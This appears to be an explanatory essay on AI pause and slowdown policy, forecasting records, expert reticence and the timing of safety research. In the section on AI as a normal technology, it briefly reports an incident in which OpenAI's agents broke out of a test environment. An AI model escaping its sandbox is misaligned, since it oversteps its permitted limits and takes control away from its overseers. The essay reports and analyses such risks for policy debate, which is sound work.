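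The time lost to a waiting period depends on how much better the new model is than the old one. Suppose a new model would make research 10 percent faster. A laboratory that has to use the old model for 75 days does work that the new one would have finished in 68, so it loses about a week. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the loss is more than five weeks. Each lost week also postpones the next model, which explains why the projected delays are longer for the later milestone.

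Limiting the growth of compute has a different effect, because developers have no stock of chips to catch up with later. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete. But this model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, in which AI keeps improving its own methods on a fixed supply of chips. If such a takeoff is possible, as the AI Futures Project fears, limiting chips would slow AI progress less.

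### When the frontier itself speeds up

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, after spending 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express, scores on a combined set of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's uncertainty about that share.

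The overall estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmarks cover work that is easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot check much of the analysis, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying the details could help other developers speed up. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR, though Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

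In informal polls, Anthropic's employees thought that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave the polls very little weight because a company does not speed up in proportion to its employees. The polls are still the best evidence yet for the feedback loop that both simulations assume. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, accepts that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but says people understand much less about how far this will accelerate capabilities or how dangerous it would be.

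If capability rises twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each new level. In Gan's scenario, shortening the takeoff from 36 months to 18 raises the productivity that the learn-first policy needs from 59 to 69 percent of the central assumption. An extra month of safety research early on is then worth more, but there are fewer months in which to take it. A pause stops being worthwhile about two months before the takeoff ends, so a government that needs six months to impose one would have to begin by month 10, when only about a fifth of the rise in capability has happened.

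These conclusions assume that safety research doesn't speed up as much as capability research. If AI doubled the pace of both, researchers would know as much about safety at each level of capability as before. Amodei argues that today's models make safety research much more productive. It is doubtful that they help it as much as capability research, because METR found the acceleration in well-specified tasks, and much safety research consists of working out what to test for.

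### Plan A

The AI Futures Project estimates that a country acting alone can slow AI development by about a year at most, while an international agreement might slow it by years or even decades. The project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by six authors including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how such an agreement could delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios, the plan would slow research, make laboratories more open, and spread power more widely among companies and countries. Companies would publish all their AI research, which would make cheating easier to spot and keep anyone from gaining a private advantage. Engineers would convert data centres so that they could run models but not train them.

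In Gan's terms, Plan A removes the deadline. If takeoff could last ten years, the minimum amount of learning would fit within it even if safety research were only about a seventh as productive as he assumes. But the ceiling on the monthly hazard would have to be far lower. A hazard of 0.049 a month for ten years gives a probability of catastrophe above 99 percent, so a long slowdown is safe only if researchers use the early years to bring the hazard down and keep it down.

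Amodei objects to any pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that alignment will probably take many years to solve and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an agreement is necessary whether or not it is likely. He favours an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

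The plan's political timetable is another weak point. In the scenario, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. A few weeks after publishing it, the AI Futures Project conceded that starting with domestic regulation may be better in reality. *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* argues that the hard questions are whether restraint between countries is feasible and desirable. It does not dismiss the idea, because political will might change dramatically and frontier AI depends on chips from a very particular supply chain, which governments could control.

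Some critics find the good outcome in 2040 too optimistic. Others expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology, in which case Plan A would delay useful inventions for no reason. Grace's argument about lopsided stakes is the natural reply to the second group. The simulations don't help resolve these disputes, because each starts from the assumption that there is or isn't an agreement.

### How a pause can backfire

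Compute overhang is the best-known danger. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. A limit that rises gradually does not meet the first condition. The AI Futures Project worries that an international agreement could collapse after leaving many chips unused, and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard.

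In Gan's simulation, overhang can reduce risk. A 12-month pause at the start, in which nobody learns anything, adds 0.028 of cumulative hazard. But the laboratory then uses its extra chips to move through the dangerous levels faster and avoids 0.2 of state hazard, so the probability of catastrophe falls by nearly 5 percentage points. After month 12.8, the same pause raises the risk. These results assume that taking a step quickly doesn't make it more dangerous. People who fear overhang believe it does, and if they are right, the sudden catch-up could cancel the gain. Gan's main policy avoids this problem by holding the laboratory to its original pace after the pause.

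If the leading companies pause, their rivals may continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months in raw capability, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much Chinese progress comes from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) and from American algorithms, so a halt in the United States would slow China too. The project also warns that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a state, so a rival may end up with the models a company builds by racing ahead. The simulations represent these effects only crudely. Gan's uses a fixed 12-month limit for the rival, which neither speeds up when the leader pauses nor slows down when there is less to copy from the leader.

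Work might also move to secret or military programmes, where outsiders could not inspect it and researchers could not share what they learned about safety. Some development already happens out of sight. In METR's report, part of the acceleration appeared only in models that Anthropic had not released. To enforce domestic rules, the project would rely on auditors inside the companies, protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties. An international agreement would also need monitoring devices on data-centre networks and early steps to limit "dark compute", meaning chips outside the agreement. Gan leaves out evasion and assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule and the regulator can measure the hazard.

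Finally, a pause might never end. In Gan's model, a permanent stop at the Automated Coder carries a total risk of catastrophe below 3 percent if safety research continues, because the remaining hazard shrinks each month. If the research achieved nothing, the risk would be about 25 percent per decade. Gan counts lost services only over a fixed number of years and leaves out the people who would have lived longer with better medicine, so his model shows much smaller losses from a permanent pause than Bostrom's does. An expiry date would guard against a permanent pause, but it would give companies a reason to stockpile chips for that date, which is how an overhang starts. A cap that rises on a published schedule, with an option to slow the rise, would reduce both dangers.

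## Hesitation among academics and policymakers

People who fear a catastrophe often complain that those who could decide on a pause or a speed limit are hesitating, and that this makes a catastrophe more likely. They argue that worried experts say less than they believe, that politicians who hear little alarm take this as a sign of safety, and that laws and research money therefore arrive later than they would have.

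Each step needs its own evidence. To show that experts hold back, researchers can compare what experts publish with what they say in private, or with what later happens. To show that politicians mistake silence for safety, researchers would have to vary what politicians hear and see whether their decisions change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar design with AI experts, randomly assigning each to read one of four texts. One text described fears about alignment, and another, a Wired article, did not discuss the subject. Repeating the experiment with legislators would test whether silence leads to inaction. To show that laws and money came late, researchers need a baseline, such as a country where the warnings came earlier. Finally, whether late safety work increases the danger depends on how productive that work is.

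### Scientists who say less than they think

Climate science offers a well-documented record of experts holding back their concerns in public. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen (2007) recalls a court case in which a lawyer for car manufacturers asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He could not, although glaciologists had expressed deep concern to him in conversation and by email. He blames a "scientific reticence" that journals and funders reward. After John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate, it seemed to Hansen that the colleagues who called Mercer alarmist did better at winning grants. Hansen admits he could not prove any of this.

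*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compares climate forecasts with measurements. In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but satellites measured a rise of 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected too much warming, but the projections in its later reports were mostly either about right or too low. Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama". They point out that a general fear of being wrong would produce errors in both directions, so scientists must fear overestimating more than underestimating.

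They also interviewed scientists about why. In February 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman promised no more press releases until there was "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who had helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that IPCC scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones they published. This is direct evidence that scientists held back, though it comes from one man describing his colleagues.

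The forecasting record is less clear. The reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite overlap in their data and cover only a few quantities. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a later comparison of the IPCC's mid-1990s projections with three decades of satellite data. heise online's *Climate change* reports a best estimate of 8 centimetres of sea-level rise, against 9 observed. The projection was about 2 centimetres too low for melting ice sheets, so the other contributions must have been about 1 centimetre too high. The total was close partly because these errors offset each other, and the largest error concerned the ice sheets, the subject on which Hansen had noticed scientists' silence.

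AI researchers are probably not reticent in the same way. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) listed reasons why they might be: the subject could become politicised, researchers might think some information too dangerous to share, and planning for powerful AI sounds like science fiction. But in May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Few climate scientists of the 1980s were that blunt. Any delay by politicians since then is therefore not due to a lack of warnings.

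### How much proof to demand

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid this kind of judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on what happens if the hypothesis is false. Rudner would demand more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

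Heather Douglas, another philosopher, took up the idea, and Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes one of her examples. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid sending home anyone who is having a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both are right because the worst error is different in each case.

Suppose someone puts the chance of a danger at 1 in 1,000 before looking at the evidence. If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, they should act only when the danger is more likely than not. That takes evidence about 1,000 times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it isn't. If missing the danger would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, they need evidence only about 10 times as likely if the danger is real.

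One objection is that scientists should only report the probability and let politicians weigh the possible errors. Rudner answered that settling on a probability also means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough. The IPCC faced this decision in 2007, when it projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100 and stated that it had left out possible rapid changes in ice flow, which it could not yet model. Hansen complains that the public took the range as the whole forecast and that newspapers reported "reduced" predictions.

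Price applies the principle to AI and concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the danger aside. He mainly criticizes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called talk of existential risk "fearmongering". He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He considers the objection that a big enough imagined disaster would then forbid everything, and replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

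That reply justifies taking the danger seriously, because studying a danger that turns out not to exist wastes little. Research therefore needs less proof than more expensive responses do. The aviation standard is harder to defend as a rule for when to build, because it leaves out what people lose by going without the technology, which for Bostrom is most of the problem.

### The evidence dilemma

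Politicians face the same choice, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by independent experts from many countries, calls the evidence dilemma. AI is advancing quickly, and governments have to make decisions about it without much scientific evidence. Measures taken early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps the dilemma but describes the risk of acting early as "entrenching ineffective interventions", which adds the worry that a bad rule will be hard to remove. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also adopted the idea.

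The 2025 edition mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. Some schemes trigger set precautions when new evidence of danger appears, and others require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. An untested model could be released under the first kind of scheme but not the second.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that waiting for evidence can be self-defeating, because much of it will not appear unless somebody requires it. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the faults but never published a report on the choices that led to them. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put hazards in writing, because an opposing attorney could read their emails to a jury. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, had to publish its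 November findings without most of the evidence it found most useful.

Researchers' habits create other gaps. They can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the subtler associations that remain are harder to measure. Past success can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had worked for or taken money from large technology companies.

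Not all of the distortion favours industry, however. AI companies gain when their models sound powerful, and a frightening test result attracts more attention than a dull one. Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess which of several calls for more evidence came from the AI debate and which from defenders of tobacco or fossil fuels. The calls are strikingly similar, but this proves little because people with honest doubts use the same words. Their complaint about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, is stronger, because the article did not disclose that five of the researchers, including Meta's head of AI research, had industry ties.

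Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules immediately. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of the largest models, risk assessments by outsiders, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15, and the United States and Britain one each.

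They also expect the paperwork to change behaviour, because ignoring a known danger becomes expensive when a company has to document dangers and courts can compare its records with its competitors'. They answer the objection that reporting leads to stricter laws by arguing that it would do so only by persuading people. They call the cost of registering a few harmless models "practically negligible". They offer no estimate, but the largest developers had already promised to follow even the more burdensome practices, such as risk assessments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, likewise asks governments to get more transparency and reporting from frontier developers.

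Some politicians have cited missing evidence as a reason not to act. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". This partly supports the argument about hesitation, though Newsom was responding to a lack of observed harm rather than to silence from experts.

Governments can also move quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave a median 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, and two days later the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not resolve the forecast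 question, because the models had already been released, but it suggests that the government was willing to act without conclusive proof.

### The case for waiting

The 17 researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise want strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy, but they do not oppose all rules. Like Casper and colleagues, they call for a registry and incident reporting, though they do not say what part regulators should play. The two groups disagree mainly about whether governments should compel disclosure now.

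Some legal scholars doubt that even disclosure is simple. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a 2024 law review article by Neel Guha, Daniel Ho and colleagues, questions whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible, and whether they would address the harms that motivate them. Ho, a Stanford law professor, was also one of the 17. A registry based on computing power, for instance, would record the wrong models if dangerous ones became cheap to train. An agency that cannot judge the reports it receives may also falsely reassure the public. This objection seems fair, especially against rules that a government passes before hiring people who understand the reports.

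The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case against emergency measures. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that a better model transforms an economy only after companies build products with it and workers and managers reorganise around those products. Safety requirements slow adoption further in areas such as medicine. In their view, this leaves time for courts, regulators and security engineers to respond.

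Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that anyone can usefully estimate the probability of extinction. Their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, argues that there are no past cases against which to check such estimates. They therefore favor policies that help in many possible futures, an approach they call resilience. They oppose tight control over who may build powerful models because it concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone exposed if the control fails. On this view, drastic action against a superintelligence that never comes would do damage without protecting anyone.

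The evidence so far partly fits this view. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania argues that the prediction of very fast improvement in AI was clearly correct, but that the predicted transformation of the world has yet to show in growth or job losses. But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that come with adoption. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July, an incident that did not depend on other organisations adopting them. Whether AI is a normal technology therefore matters a great deal for jobs and misinformation, but much less for what a model might do inside the company that built it.

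### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Another objection is that worried experts talk too much about extinction, which draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and misinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords similarly called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

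*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge of distraction into two claims. The first is that talk of extinction has effects such as more hype and investment or a bigger public role for technology executives. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper questions both claims, and adds that rules on current harms may also reduce existential risk, in which case the two causes help each other.

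Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract ordinary people from the immediate harms of AI. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how serious they would be.

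The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Concern about immediate harms should have fallen if people had a fixed supply of attention. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

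One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just missing significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a small, insignificant increase of 0.11 points. It would probably have detected a real effect of the original size, so the drop looks like chance.

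The experiments test only part of the distraction charge, though. Participants read a few headlines once, answered immediately, and could rate every harm as serious. A parliamentary committee with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Counts of hearings, grants and enforcement cases before and after the warnings of 2023 would be better evidence of effects on institutions.

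Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned of imminent superintelligence gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation, which sped up the race they wanted to slow. If he is right, some of the experts' hesitation was useful. But the companies could have gotten publicity without these warnings, since they advertised themselves and had products that customers wanted. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, which warnings about extinction can hardly explain. His point about governments is more plausible, because officials who hear that a technology could decide the fate of the world may well want to own it.

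### How the forecasts fared

Marcus also quotes a writer who says that the predictions of people worried about AI have been wrong almost without exception. But measurable forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

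Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company heads slightly overestimated it. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wild when it came out, was among the most accurate forecasts, and events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast predicted too slow a pace. The forecast correctly expected progress to come from ever larger amounts of computing power, but centred its estimate for artificial general intelligence on the 2050s, which now looks about 20 years too late.

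The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of its 172 questions that had been resolved. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. AI won gold in July 2025. Across four such AI milestones, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. These underestimates look like the climate scientists' error on the side of least drama, but reticence probably doesn't explain them. Superforecasters had less professional reason than AI experts to sound cautious about AI, yet their forecasts were further off. Both groups also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon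 capture, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

Later surveys have not fully corrected the error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026 of the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, but METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The same experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms top professionals in every desk job at a reasonable cost, was 2050.

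Forecasts about daily life and work have done worse, and they have erred in the other direction by predicting too much too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tally of public predictions by AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five by August 2026, and only the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses included AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 and AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the ledger covers bold claims rather than careful forecasts.

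The oldest failed prediction was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, now gives two reasons he was wrong, according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026). Cheaper scans led hospitals to order more of them, and he had based his view of the job on one former student who never talked to patients. Townhall, a conservative outlet, takes this as a warning against legislating on the basis of expert fears. Software does now read scans, as Hinton expected, but he was wrong about how hospitals would respond. His mistake is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of unemployment, but it is not clear evidence about whether AI might escape control.

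### Speed and danger

Most experts think faster AI progress is more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10 percent if it was rapid. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. An expert with these estimates who thought rapid progress 20 percent likely and slow progress 80 percent likely would put the overall risk at 3.6 percent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2). If recent events convinced them that rapid progress was 60 percent likely, their estimate would rise to 6.8 percent. People who underestimated the speed of progress should therefore worry more than they did.

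But the 10 percent is itself a guess, which benchmark scores cannot confirm or refute. A sceptic who thinks that even rapid progress carries a risk of only 0.1 percent can admit to having been wrong about every benchmark without changing that estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor are in a similar position, since their argument depends on how AI spreads and how well people can defend against it. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for a connection between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero. The test was weak, because only a fifth of the questions had answers and many of those were not about AI, but its results give neither side a reason to claim that its forecasters are more accurate.

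Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would teach people almost nothing about the risk until it was too late. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 1 percent. Someone who began by thinking that this estimate and no risk at all were equally likely to be right would still give the estimate a probability of 49.7 percent if no catastrophe had happened by 2030.

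Smaller disasters would be more informative. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these figures imply only about a 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031. Some forecasters on the panel expected events like these to lead to protective laws before anything worse happened.

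## Whether earlier safety research reduces risk

Delaying safety research makes a catastrophe more likely only if earlier research would have reduced the risk. People who wanted a pause in 2023 assumed it would have, because researchers could have used the extra months to study existing models. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the idea of a pause had "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time.

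### What a pause in 2023 could have taught

Amodei argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

An earlier mistake by Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021, supports this view. Christiano had hoped that AI systems could help people judge hard questions by debating them or splitting them into parts, and he expected this to start working with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that he had been off by about two orders of magnitude. He thought the best argument against his early work was that he could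 have waited for bigger models and meanwhile tried methods better suited to small ones.

Other opponents of the 2023 pause had reasons unrelated to research. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, doubted that a global pause was achievable and feared that the system needed to enforce one would make permanent tyranny more likely. The Indian Express reported that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers objected that the open letter ignored existing misuse of AI.

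Safety work in 2023 could still have been useful even if Amodei is right about the pause. The first step of his plan is to place outside evaluators such as METR inside AI companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 2023 as the founding year of METR, the testing group Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. If they had started in 2026, Amodei would have had far fewer evaluators to invite, though none of them needed a pause to get started.

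A pause would also have postponed the arrival of dangerous models, perhaps by less than six months once laboratories had caught up. That would have left more time for work whose pace doesn't depend on the state of AI, such as training researchers or passing laws. But much of the interest in AI safety since 2023 probably came from people seeing what new models could do, so a pause might have slowed the safety work too.

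### Which work should come early

In a 2014 essay, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that the best time to work on reducing existential risk depends on the kind of work. Research on a specific danger is subject to what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done immediately might well have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

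Other work is more valuable early. Training has more time to be useful, and an hour spent recruiting people could bring in a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so hiring more people cannot fully make up for lost years. Ord was least sure about this need for sequence, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

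When he wrote, the median expert in a survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on recruiting, training and choosing a direction, and turning to specific dangers afterwards. That decade ended in 2024, so his timing fits well with Amodei's view of when models became worth studying.

Ord later added a counterargument from Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the danger arrives early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra researcher-year will matter more. Suppose one more researcher-year is worth 1/500 if 500 came before it and 1/5,000 if 5,000 did. The danger has a 10 percent chance of arriving early, after 500 researcher-years, and otherwise arrives after 5,000. A researcher-year done now helps in both cases and is worth 0.00038 on average (0.1/500 + 0.9/5,000), compared with 0.00018 for one done later, which helps only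 if the danger arrives late.

Working now is then better unless nearsightedness cuts the value of early work by more than about half. Ord thought the loss might be nine-tenths, which would favour waiting. But if the chance of an early danger were 50 percent, the year of work done now would be worth eleven times as much as the later one before that loss, and still slightly more after it. Since most forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress, the case for working early was probably stronger than it looked in 2014.

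Research also helps only if somebody can act on it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research evaluates how risky models are, and that such research is much less useful if developers cannot hold back in response.

### How much safety research there is

The newest count of safety papers, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 by subject, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety accounted for 0.3 percent of papers in 2019, 1.5 percent in 2023 and 8.3 percent in 2026, though one of the three conferences had not yet met that year. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied a similar method to ten conferences, including some on language and ethics, and found that safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025.

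Both counts leave out blog posts, company reports and unpublished papers, where much safety research appears. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition and counts about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research. ETO's later *AI safety* covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. Authors at American organisations contributed to 21 percent of them and authors at Chinese organisations to 12 percent, but annual output grew by 66 percent in the United States and by 365 percent in China.

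*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical safety research in 2025 and 500 on related policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These are rough guesses based on team web pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years rise with each revision, which suggests that the current one is 50 to 100 percent too low. Another estimated that capability research grows 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with 21 percent for technical safety staff.

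Between 2022 and 2025, the number of technical safety staff doubled, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. Most of the growth came from outside safety institutions. A known safety organisation or funder backed five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 available in full in 2026. This weakens the argument from long lead times, because it suggests that other researchers can move into safety quickly once the models interest them.

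However, these newcomers may not be working on the dangers that worry Ord or Amodei. Across all years, 657 papers were about interpretability, which studies what happens inside models, and only nine were about control, which aims to prevent harm from untrusted models. The count does not measure how relevant each paper is to existential risk. Silva, who argues that the field defines catastrophe too narrowly, found that only 11 percent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race.

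Companies publish less than universities but have more influence. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a company's paper has up to a 9 percent chance of being among the most-cited 1 percent, compared with 1 to 2 percent for a university's.

Less is known about money and computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20 percent of the compute it had then secured on aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The 5 percent safety share in Gan's simulations is only an assumption. In those simulations, shifting more compute from customers to early safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new AI model.

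### Safety work that made AI more useful

Safety research can increase risk if it speeds up capability research. The best-known dispute over whether this has happened concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped develop at OpenAI from 2017 as a step towards alignment. People compare a model's answers, researchers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

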